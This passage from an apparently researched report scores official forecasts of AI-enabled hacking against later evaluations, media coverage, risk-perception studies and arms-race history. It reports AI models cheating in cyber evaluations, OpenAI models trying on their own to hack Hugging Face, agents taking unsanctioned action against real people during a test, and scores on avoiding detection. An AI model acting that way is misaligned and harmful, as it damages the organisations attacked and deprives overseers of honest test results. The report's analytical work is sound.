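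| AI will further shorten the time from a flaw's disclosure to its use in attacks | Almost certainly | Tests make it plausible, but AI's effect is hard to isolate |
| The biggest development will be AI that helps find and exploit flaws | Highly likely | True |
| More kinds of attacker will get AI intrusion tools | Highly likely | True |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable, if defences lag | Realistic possibility | Too early to score |
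| Someone will develop fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish | Unlikely | No clear public case, but much closer than expected |
| There will be a technical surprise | Likely | True |

Five of the six key judgments in the document contain "almost certainly", and most of those five were safe predictions. NCSC deserves more credit for identifying the discovery and exploitation of flaws as the main development, because in 2024 it had emphasized fake emails and other deception.

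NCSC's riskiest forecast was that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely, and whether it came true depends on how strictly it is read. A strict scorer could say that nobody has yet shown such an attack from start to finish, because the models in the best-known government tests start with access to the network, and most of the practice networks had no defenders. But NCSC also wrote that skilled people "will need to remain in the loop". Models have since taken over whole practice networks without help, so that claim was wrong for weakly defended targets by the spring of 2026. "Unlikely" was a reasonable estimate in May 2025 but would be a poor one now.

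In the judgment about exploitation time, AI's effect is hard to separate from an older trend. The security company Mandiant found that attackers took 32 days on average to exploit a flaw in 2021 and 2022, and five in 2023. AI cannot explain much of that fall, because the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks as late as spring 2024. NCSC put the figure at "days" in May 2025. In June 2026 the Five Eyes agencies wrote that the window was shrinking "ever more quickly", which implies a measured rate, but they gave no number to compare with later ones.

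### The American threat assessments

The American agencies published much less that outsiders could check. ODNI (2025) reported that the Chinese army "probably plans" to use language models to create fake news, imitate people and "enable attack networks". Because this is a claim about intention, confirming it would take a planning document or an operation that investigators could trace to the army. The hacking carried out with Claude later that year does not confirm it, because Uren connects the hackers with the Ministry of State Security, a separate intelligence service. ODNI also judged that China almost certainly has a strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030, but China had publicly announced much the same aim in 2017.

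A year later the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote that AI has "the potential" to influence offensive and defensive cyber operations. The separate passage on cyber threats does not mention AI. The agencies used information up to 14 March 2026, and 24 days later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

The word "potential" was out of date even without Mythos, because hackers were already using AI. Defense One (2026) reported that Tulsi Gabbard, the country's most senior intelligence official, told senators that same month about an August 2025 data-extortion operation in which the perpetrators used an AI tool against governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. Her description matches a case that Anthropic had published at the time, so her example was already public.

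### Three readings of the June 2026 forecast

In the June forecast, "months" has to mean less than two years if it is to differ from "years", and June 2027 is a fair deadline. The transformation that the agencies predicted can then mean at least three things:

| Reading | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: the best models will do hacking and repair work that used to need skilled people | Large gains in repeated tests, including tests on real software and defended networks | Scores that level off after June 2026 |
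| Spread: the restricted abilities of June 2026 will become available to anyone | A freely downloadable model that matches the restricted ones | A downloadable model that is still far behind in June 2027 |
| Practice: attacks and defence in the real world will change | A sharp break in breaches, losses or repair times that investigators can trace to AI | Continuation of the trends from before 2026 |

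### Ability

The best public evidence on ability comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models but is not an intelligence agency. It built a practice network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By May a newer version had succeeded in six of ten.

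AISI also measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. So part of the transformation that the Five Eyes agencies forecast in June had already happened in April. A reader who extended AISI's 4.7-month trend would have expected the length to grow by a factor of 2.4 in the next six months (2 to the power of 6/4.7).

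Models kept improving after June. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a browser component and a mobile device, but it did not solve any of the hardest challenges or break into a fully hardened target. It scored 52% on tasks about avoiding detection, compared with 51% for its predecessor.

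These tests can understate or overstate what models can do. AISI limits how much text a model may process per task, to keep results comparable over time, and this understates what a determined attacker could get from it. AISI also reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which can inflate scores. Neither problem can explain gains this large and consistent. The forecast looks correct so far if it is read as a claim about ability, with fully hardened targets as the main exception.

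Defenders also gained. In a two-week exercise, AISI had frontier models search a copy of its own research platform and found a previously unknown error that let attackers impersonate other users. This finding and the 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic's partners reported support the defensive half of the forecast. However, finding a flaw protects users only once someone repairs it, and repairs are much harder to count.

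### Spread

If the forecast is read as being about the spread of capabilities, whether it came true depends on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, modify and run privately. The developer cannot recall such a model, monitor its use or stop users from removing its safeguards. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that this gap did not show whether open-weight models would reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview made.

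The forecasts did not come true at first. Moonshot AI, one of the Chinese companies accused of distillation, released Kimi K3 on 16 July. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, gave models 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3 did complete "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts.

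Three months later Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's own hacking test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. As Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains, the model gets the source code and a short hint, and must take control of the program within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

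| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the safety cuts | 90.5% |

The safety cuts, which removed security-related material from training, lowered the model's score by 9.5 points. It still scored far above Kimi K3, so most of the skill evidently came with general programming ability. This undercuts an assumption in NCSC's 2024 assessment that attackers would need their own high-quality data to train AI for serious hacking, since they could wait for someone else to train a model that is good at programming.

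Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, and AISI tested the model on new practice networks with stronger security. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched Mythos 5 on three of them, though neither model completed the hardest one. Faisal (2026) adds in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that one of the three had antivirus software running on every machine, that a successful run cost about $42, and that Kimi refused nothing.

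In June, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners. Less than five months later, anyone with enough computing power could download a model that performed about as well on these tests. If the agencies meant that such capabilities would spread, their forecast came true seven months before the forecast period ended.

### Practice and damage

There is much less evidence that AI has changed what happens to real victims. Many attackers clearly use AI. Anthropic's researchers sorted a year of real cases by attack technique in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). The cases came from 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026, according to a summary, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). Google also found that AI made attackers more productive at several stages of an attack, as reported in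 iAfrica's *Google warns of rising AI use by state-backed hackers in late 2025*. But a banned account shows only that someone was caught trying something, not that a victim lost anything or that the same person would have failed without AI.

Uren describes a more skilled user, an espionage group called SilkParasite that targets governments in Central Asia. The security company Bitdefender identified seven of the group's remote-control programs and found signs of AI use in the code, such as leftover test functions. The group seems to use AI as an ordinary software team would, to build more tools faster. Victims might never notice the change, and it wouldn't show up in a count of breaches, but a group that can quickly replace exposed tools is harder to track and stop.

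In some of the most autonomous attacks of 2026, AI models acted without direction from an adversary. In July, OpenAI models tried on their own to hack Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the site fended them off with some effort, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a test the same month. The British forecasts and the June statement were about people misusing AI, and none of them mentioned that AI might do such things on its own.

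Models can become much more capable before attacks cause more damage, because attackers still have to get into the network, avoid detection, and turn access into money or secrets. GPT-6 Astra was no better than its predecessor at avoiding detection. Many criminals already do well with stolen passwords and have little reason to change, and defenders are using the same models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights had been public for only about a month by early December, hardly long enough for attackers to adopt the model and investigators to trace the results. If the June forecast is read as a claim about practice, it is therefore unproven, with six months left.

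### When a warning prevents the harm

Even complete figures on damage would not show whether the warning was right, because the warning may have changed them. Suppose the agencies warned that hackers would break into 100 companies, and without the warning the hackers would have done so. Half of the companies improved their defences after reading it, and the hackers got into only 60. An outsider who sees 60 break-ins may conclude that the agencies exaggerated, because nobody can observe how many there would have been without the warning.

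In 2025, the NCSC saw a realistic possibility of critical systems becoming more vulnerable, "assuming a lag, or no change to cyber security mitigations". Stating that assumption was honest, but if defences improve even slightly, it fails and nobody can score the forecast.

One way to test a forecast is to compare organisations that followed the advice with those that did not. If slow patchers suffered three times as many AI-assisted break-ins as fast ones, the threat was probably real. But companies that patch quickly tend to be better run in other ways, so the comparison would overstate the benefit of the advice. A more reliable method is to put decoy computers on the internet, leave them unpatched and record how soon attackers exploit each newly disclosed flaw. Warnings do not change how the decoys are defended, so the results would measure the threat directly, provided that attackers did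 not learn to recognise the decoys.

Forecasts about ability suffer less from this problem, since a company that patches its servers does not make a model any worse at hacking, although the model's developer can. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cyber risk (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the release), and in October China proposed restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot's cuts to its new Kimi model's hacking ability are unusual because the company also tested a version without them, so outsiders can see how much difference they made. There is no sign that the Five Eyes statement prompted any of these decisions.

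### Ahead of the experts or behind them

If secret intelligence had given the agencies an advantage, they should have made at least some claims before public experts did. The best candidate is from January 2024, when NCSC stated that all types of attacker, including states, were already using AI. Three weeks later, Microsoft and OpenAI named five state-linked groups that had used OpenAI's models. NCSC may have known this from intelligence, or the companies may have told it before they published. It was also an easy guess, since many office workers were using chatbots by then.

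The agencies matched or trailed public experts on the pace of progress. The American assessment of March 2026 was clearly behind. Its drafters may not have known what Anthropic was about to announce, or they may have known and kept the company's secret. In June the agencies roughly matched the experts, as CyberScoop noted at the time. AISI had written in May that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling in "months, not years", and the agencies used almost the same words a few weeks later.

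AISI also said in its July article that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had prompted the international warnings. The article does not name the June statement, but the description fits, and AISI works with NCSC, one of the signatories. The June forecast therefore more likely rested on tests of commercial models than on espionage. Secrecy is also a weaker reason for leaving the evidence out, because the British government had already published much of it.

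The agencies may still hold secret information that they chose not to use, particularly about which states are using AI and against whom, but their published record on AI shows little sign of it.

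## How official warnings change beliefs about AI risk

Most people who heard about the June statement probably never read it. They saw a headline or a security company's comment, so its effect on their beliefs depended partly on how others described it.

### Believing, worrying and acting

Risk perception is a person's sense of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. It involves feelings as well as estimates. The psychologist Paul Slovic showed in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that laypeople rate a hazard as riskier the more uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic it seems, and that they give less weight to expected deaths than experts do.

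A warning can change whether people believe a threat is real, how much they worry about it and whether they act. People often do one of these without the others. A finance director may accept that AI speeds up hacking but expect insurance to cover any loss. The head of IT may worry constantly but have no money to replace old servers. A board may pay for the servers because its lawyer told it to, without having an opinion about AI.

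People also distinguish AI's danger to society from its danger to themselves. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 American adults from October 2025. On a five-point scale, 48.6% chose one of the top two ratings for AI's risk to society, but 24.1% did so for the risk to themselves.

People who worry about AI may still not act. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a British research group's grant proposal on Manifund, describes a "mobilization gap" between the majorities who tell pollsters they are concerned about AI and the few who join a campaign. Frightening people more may not close this gap. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Existential risk, such as human extinction, had the least potential in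 every demographic group.

### How the statement changed in the retelling

Roger Kasperson and colleagues introduced the term "social amplification of risk" in a 1988 paper. They argued that news of a hazard passes through "stations" such as journalists, scientists, politicians and friends. Each picks out some details, interprets them and passes the result on, which can make the risk seem larger or smaller. People's reactions then have further effects, such as new spending, new rules or lost trust.

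In *Bad News Has Wings* (2018), Robert Jagiello and Thomas Hills tested how information about risks changes as people pass it on. They gave volunteers balanced information about either nuclear power, a frightening subject, or food additives, a less frightening one. Each volunteer wrote a message for the next person in a chain. The messages became more negative along the chain, especially for nuclear power, and showing people the original text again did not correct the bias.

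The June statement also changed as it was reported. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies had forecast a change in offensive and defensive capabilities, but several outlets reported a forecast of models that could cause enormous damage. The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber* opened with models "capable of taking down governments and businesses" and credited the Guardian. In a CNN report, Scripps News described attacks that could "overwhelm the defenses" of governments and businesses. Davies's *AI cyber threat is 'months, not years' away, Western intelligence agencies warn* described the models "wreaking havoc" on them. The agencies did not mention governments as targets, and the word "government" appears in their statement only in the names of two of the signatories' organisations.

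Other outlets added details. TechRadar's *'Act now'* described the models as "specialized for cyber attacks", and IBTimes UK named banks as a target in the headline of *Five Eyes Sounds Alarm Over AI Threat*. The most extreme headline was probably Landes's *Why Intel Agencies Say AI Could Destroy Governments By Next Year*, though the article itself is milder and explains that nobody fears AI independently dismantling governments.

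Some coverage and commentary also misapplied the word "months". Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* put such attacks in the future, although it also quoted the agencies' claim that adversaries were already using AI. In *Five Eyes AI cyber warning prompts calls for faster defence* (Tarre, 2026), Martyn Beal of the security company TrendAI said AI was cutting the time between vulnerability and exploitation "from years to months". The agencies gave no such figures, and attackers already needed only days to exploit a vulnerability.

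Some outlets misidentified who issued the warning. Gizmodo's *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent* called the signatories "the intelligence chiefs of all five countries", although they run cyber security bodies. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026) attributed the statement to the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council, a forum for the bodies that scrutinise intelligence agencies.

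The statement supports some of these inferences much better than others:

| Inference | Support in the agencies' text |
|---|---|
| Attackers already use AI | Stated directly |
| AI will greatly change both hacking and defence within months | Stated directly, but without saying how |
| Assumptions about cyber risk may soon be out of date | Stated directly |
| Some organisations will suffer breaches | Stated directly, with no date or scale |
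| Models able to defeat governments' defences are months away | Not stated; it requires reading "transforming" as a victory for attackers |
| Governments and businesses will be devastated within months | None |

Not everyone exaggerated the warning. The Standard's headline, *AI can outpace cybersecurity norms in months*, was close to the text, and the summary by ASD, one of the signatories' agencies, applied "months" to assumptions about risk. The law firm Mishcon de Reya understated the warning in *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), writing that AI was "likely to increase cyber risk" over the coming months, although the agencies had said it was already doing so. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) called the statement "light on details".

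The agencies share the blame for the exaggeration. They wrote a memorable sentence about timing but were vague about what would happen, so journalists had to fill in the details. According to IOActive's *The Five Eyes AI Shift in Cyber Risk Statement* (2026), the head of Britain's NCSC had pointed to a more precise forecast in a speech five days earlier. It said that by 2028, attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across Britain's critical infrastructure. That forecast included a kind of harm, a date and a probability, and its timeline was much longer than months.

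Nobody seems to have measured what readers believed before and after the coverage, so it is unclear how many took the stronger versions literally. Most of the articles quoted the agencies' main forecast word for word, so anyone who read past the headline could have noticed the difference.

### What security practitioners made of it

Some practitioners thought the danger was greater than most people realised. John Strand, who runs a security testing company and spent 15 years in the Five Eyes intelligence community, told ClearanceJobs that defenders were "horribly behind" in understanding how fast AI can move through an attack. But Steven Swift of Suzu Labs, another security company, told the same outlet that the warning was "just fear-mongering around offensive AI capabilities".

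Strand and Swift disagree less than they appear to. Both think AI can already help run an attack from beginning to end, but they differ on whether speed alone makes a new threat. Swift argues that AI agents follow the same steps as human hackers, so the old defences still apply and the real problem is that organisations never paid for them. Strand argues that an attack at machine speed leaves defenders much less time, even if every step is familiar. Who is right probably depends on the defender, because a company that installs updates within hours has less to fear from faster attackers than one that takes a month.

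Kristen Santora of the company Invi Grid objected that the warning could make organisations focus on outside attackers when they should also check the AI systems they run themselves.

Swift also said that if mentioning AI "suddenly gets more buy-in", it would be a win for security. Others more openly welcomed the statement as leverage. IOActive told security chiefs that it gave them "a clear external reference point when seeking budget". In *Thought for the week*, a column for privacy professionals, the lawyer Hengesbaugh advised senior leaders to approve budget requests of this kind wherever reasonably possible.

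Hengesbaugh's legal argument shows how a warning can lead to action without persuading anyone. Many laws require companies to take "reasonable" or "appropriate" security measures, and what counts as reasonable becomes stricter as threats grow and defensive tools improve. A director who doubts the six agencies may therefore still follow their advice, because a court or regulator could ask after a breach why the company had ignored it.

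Many of the people who praised the warning sell security. In Tarre's collection of reactions, an executive at Horizon3.ai, which sells automated penetration testing, concluded that companies need continuous automated penetration testing. IOActive's article ends with a list of its own services. Their agreement with the agencies is weak evidence that the forecast is right, though they could still be correct. No one has published figures on whether security budgets rose because of the statement.

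### Does a false alarm ruin the next warning?

If hackers cause no spectacular damage by the middle of 2027, people who remember the headlines may count the warning as a false alarm, even though the agencies never forecast such damage. They may then respond less to later warnings, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. Nobody has studied this effect for AI warnings, and most of the research concerns weather.

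Laboratory experiments have found that false alarms can weaken people's responses to later warnings. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described experiments in which volunteers waited for an electric shock that the experimenter then cancelled. When the experimenter announced another shock, their physical fear responses, such as changes in heart rate, were weaker. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, describes a study in which participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer. Those who got a high rate of false alarms made worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

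Field studies have produced more conflicting results. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Other factors being equal, a tornado's expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher and its expected injuries 14 to 32% higher where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher. This is the most worrying result in the literature because it counts deaths and injuries. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone had heard a warning and ignored it.

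For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States in four surveys and found little sign of the cry wolf effect. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but residents thought the warnings were more accurate than that. Their impressions did not match the actual false alarm rate in their county, and that rate did not predict whether they reported taking shelter. Residents may have described their own behaviour too favourably.

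Researchers have also studied false alarms for hurricanes, where heeding a warning is more expensive. In 1996 officials ordered coastal residents of South Carolina to evacuate for Hurricane Bertha and again, less than two months later, for Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed the residents for *Crying Wolf* (1998) and found that the earlier false alarm had little influence on their decisions about evacuating for Fran.

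False alarms often have only a small effect, partly because people don't keep count of them. If a storm hits the next county instead, people may think the warning was right and they were lucky. They also rarely rely on the warning alone, since they can check the sky, the forecast and what their neighbours are doing. And sheltering for half an hour is a minor inconvenience compared with being caught in a tornado.

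A company's directors cannot see AI hacking coming the way a homeowner can see a tornado, and replacing old systems may take years. They therefore have more reason than a homeowner to resent a warning that came to nothing. But a tornado warning expires within about an hour, while the June forecast is so vague that it may never clearly fail. Some directors may stop paying attention to it without ever deciding that it was false. LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment suggests that stating a probability would partly help, because people who know that a forecast gave an event a 70% chance are less likely to feel cheated if it doesn't happen.

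### Warnings that say what to do

Warnings tend to work better when they tell people what they can do. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined results from 127 papers with more than 27,000 participants. On average, messages designed to frighten people changed attitudes, intentions or behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. The effect was larger when the message also assured people that they could take the recommended action and that it would work, and when people had to take the action only once.

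In *Using Protection Motivation Theory in the Design of Nudges* (2019), René van Bavel and colleagues tested security notices on 2,024 internet users in five European countries. One notice explained how to reduce the risk, and another stressed what could go wrong. Both made people behave more securely, but the practical notice worked significantly better, and combining the two was no more effective than using the practical one alone.

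Good evidence therefore supports the agencies' choice to fill most of their statement with advice. Many outlets repeated the advice too, though below the headline. But frightening messages are less effective at promoting actions that people must keep repeating, such as installing updates. The advice is also harder for some readers to follow. Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney told CNN that small and medium-sized businesses that had invested too little would be "like sitting ducks". Small firms that cannot afford the recommended measures receive the warning but can do little about it.

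### Who persuades the public about AI risk

People might give a warning from signals intelligence agencies more weight than one from a company or a scientist, but the polls do not test this directly. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) asked 1,690 American adults whom they trusted more to judge the safety of AI models. Thirty percent chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and more than half chose neither. "The government" in that question means an administration in a public dispute with Anthropic, and people may view a security agency quite differently.

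Independent experts do better than either when they are among the choices. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 Americans, carried out by the polling company YouGov in late 2025, that asked which institutions they trusted to make decisions about AI:

| Institution | Share who trust it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
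| AI companies | 15% |

The result is unfavourable to the company that paid for it, which makes it easier to believe. But the question was about decisions, and people can believe a warning from someone they don't want making decisions. Trust in official information in general is also low and falling. Less than half of American adults trust information from government agencies, according to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026).

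How much people trust a source only roughly predicts whether it will persuade them. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research company Engagious, reports on focus groups that tracked people's moment-by-moment reactions to messages. In July, participants heard that they should take catastrophic risks seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced those warnings with the story of OpenAI's models hacking Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard before, and the effect was sizeable. Engagious also changed other parts of the script and did not assign people to versions at random, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Still, the result fits the case for publishing evidence, since describing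 an incident seemed to persuade people when citing well-known figures had not.

There is little evidence on scientists, and some of it concerns support for AI rather than beliefs about its risks. In two experiments reported in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), telling people about a scientific consensus raised their support for AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who attended an event at Harvard. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. The paper reports odds of 512 to 1 against chance, which is what nine increases and no decreases would give, so the 60% is probably nine of about fifteen people. They had also chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group.

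No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare security officials with companies and scientists as messengers about AI risk. Researchers could easily run one by showing everyone the same sentence, attributing it at random to the NSA, an AI company or a group of university scientists, and then asking about belief, worry and plans to act. Verasight used this design to test a proposal on AI companies' stock, and support fell from 69% to 64% when it named Senator Bernie Sanders as the source. Naming an agency might produce a similar shift in either direction, and perhaps in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans, since Americans' opinions of the agencies depend on who is president.

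Polls taken after June cannot isolate the effect of official warnings, because other events may also have changed people's beliefs. By September, warnings from inside the AI companies were reaching a wide audience as "a safety alarm", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A rise in public concern that autumn could have come from those warnings, the Hugging Face incident or fears about jobs.

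### Does a hacking warning crowd out other risks?

The agencies wrote only about cyber security and did not mention AI-designed weapons, mass unemployment or systems that escape human control. Psychologists have suggested that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that more concern about one danger reduces concern about others. If so, an official warning about hackers could make people worry less about the other dangers of AI.

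The best evidence on AI suggests that warnings about future catastrophe do not distract people from present harms. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes research by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich, in which more than 10,000 people read different accounts of AI. Those who read about future catastrophe became more concerned about it, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and disinformation. The experiment did not test a warning about hacking, and it measured reactions soon after people read the accounts.

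In *Examining Evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses* (2023), Matthew Sisco and colleagues found that people who became more worried about COVID-19 did not become less worried about climate change, but did pay less attention to it. Attention may matter more than worry for AI policy, because a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. Officials could concentrate on hacking while the public stays just as worried about jobs.

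A hacking warning might also raise concern about AI in general. The British charity CARE headlined its report *Intelligence agencies warn that AI is months away from causing havoc* (2026), with no mention of hackers. In the Engagious focus groups, a hacking incident made catastrophic risks plausible, but in that case the AI had acted on its own. The June statement describes AI as a tool used by adversaries, a danger most people already find easier to imagine. Anthropic's survey found more Americans worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue".

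Specialists don't put hacking far ahead of other dangers either. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three risks that concerned them most from a list of 24. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, listed as a single risk, which 26.8% of the experts picked, just ahead of the centralisation of power at 23.5%. Random picking would have given each risk 12.5%, so experts do single out weapons and cyberattacks, but nearly three quarters of them didn't pick it.

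## How public judgments can speed up or slow down an AI race

Rival governments read public warnings too. If Western agencies announce that AI will soon transform hacking, Chinese leaders might spend more to develop those capabilities first, or they might decide that both sides have reason to be careful. Research on arms races gives some support for either response.

### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in 1950. This can happen even when neither side wants a war, because a state that buys missiles to deter an attack looks much like a state preparing to attack.

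Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and outsiders cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI models that find software flaws are hard to classify as either, because the flaws they find can be repaired or exploited. When the six agency heads urged companies in June 2026 to defend themselves with AI, they were recommending tools that a Chinese official could easily see as weapons.

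Race dynamics are the pressure on competing developers or states to move faster and spend less on safety because rivals may get ahead. A race to build a dangerous technology can therefore end badly even if nobody uses the technology as a weapon.

Whether a warning affects a race depends on what leaders already believe. Suppose two governments must each choose whether to race or hold back, and the outcomes are worth this much to one of them:

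| Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 2 |

According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), people who favour racing to build AI with general abilities see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever its rival does. The paper disputes this view. If the people who favour racing are right, a warning about the rival changes nothing, because the government was going to race anyway.

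Now suppose that leaders come to believe that any race endangers everyone, and that this danger costs each country 2 whoever is racing:

| Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | −2 |
| Race | 3 | 0 |

Holding back is now better if the rival does the same, and racing is better if the rival races. A government should hold back if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that its rival will. If it puts that chance at 80%, holding back is worth 2.8 and racing 2.4. At 60%, holding back is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8. A public judgment that lowers a government's confidence in its rival from 80% to 60% would therefore start a race. A judgment that first convinces both governments of the shared danger would make restraint possible.

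### The argument that warnings speed up a race

The case for expecting acceleration has four premises:

1. A public judgment makes a rival look more capable or more hostile than people had thought.
2. The country's leaders believe it.
3. They respond by going faster, and take more risks to do so.
4. The rival sees this and does the same.

Beliefs about a rival can drive a weapons programme. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites Albert Einstein, who urged President Franklin Roosevelt to support atomic research but later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one. However, scientists and officials shared their fears about the German programme in private. Evidence that public judgments speed up a race would have to come from a case in which the claims about a rival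 were public.

### The missile gap

The best-known case is the missile gap, the supposed Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) that dominated American defence politics from 1957 to 1961. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957, and that October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American agencies then had to forecast how many of these missiles it would build. Their secret estimates changed a great deal:

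| Date of the estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes at some time between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | Possibly 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | By mid-1961, 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA) or 200 (Air Force) |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place, with few more coming soon |
| Actual number in 1961 | 4 |

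The actual figure is from Emery-Xu and colleagues, who put the American force at 40 when Washington learned of its mistake. The gap was in America's favour. The largest forecasts, from 1958, described what Soviet industry could build, but people who repeated the numbers often left out that qualification.

The government did not publish these estimates, but versions of them got out. In December 1957 the *Washington Post* reported that a secret advisory panel, the Gaither Committee, had concluded that the United States would soon be dangerously exposed. The following summer the columnist Joseph Alsop printed a forecast that the Soviets would have 1,000 ICBMs in 1961 and the United States would have 70. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, took similarly alarming figures to the CIA and the president after getting them from an executive at Convair, the company that built the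 Atlas missile. John F. Kennedy spoke of the missile gap in the Senate and then made it a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added to the alarm by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

President Dwight Eisenhower doubted the missile gap, partly because U-2 spy planes had photographed Soviet territory and found very few missile sites. He could not cite the photographs in public without admitting to the flights. When Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress in January 1960 that the estimates had come down, he explained that analysts now forecast what the Soviet Union would probably build rather than what it could build. Senator Stuart Symington accused the administration of juggling the intelligence to balance the budget. With the U-2 evidence still secret, the correction looked politicised, although the lower figures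 were much closer to the truth.

The correction reached the public slowly even after Kennedy won. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in a background briefing that there was no missile gap, and the White House disowned the remark. New satellite photographs confirmed this by September. A month later McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, made American superiority plain in a speech.

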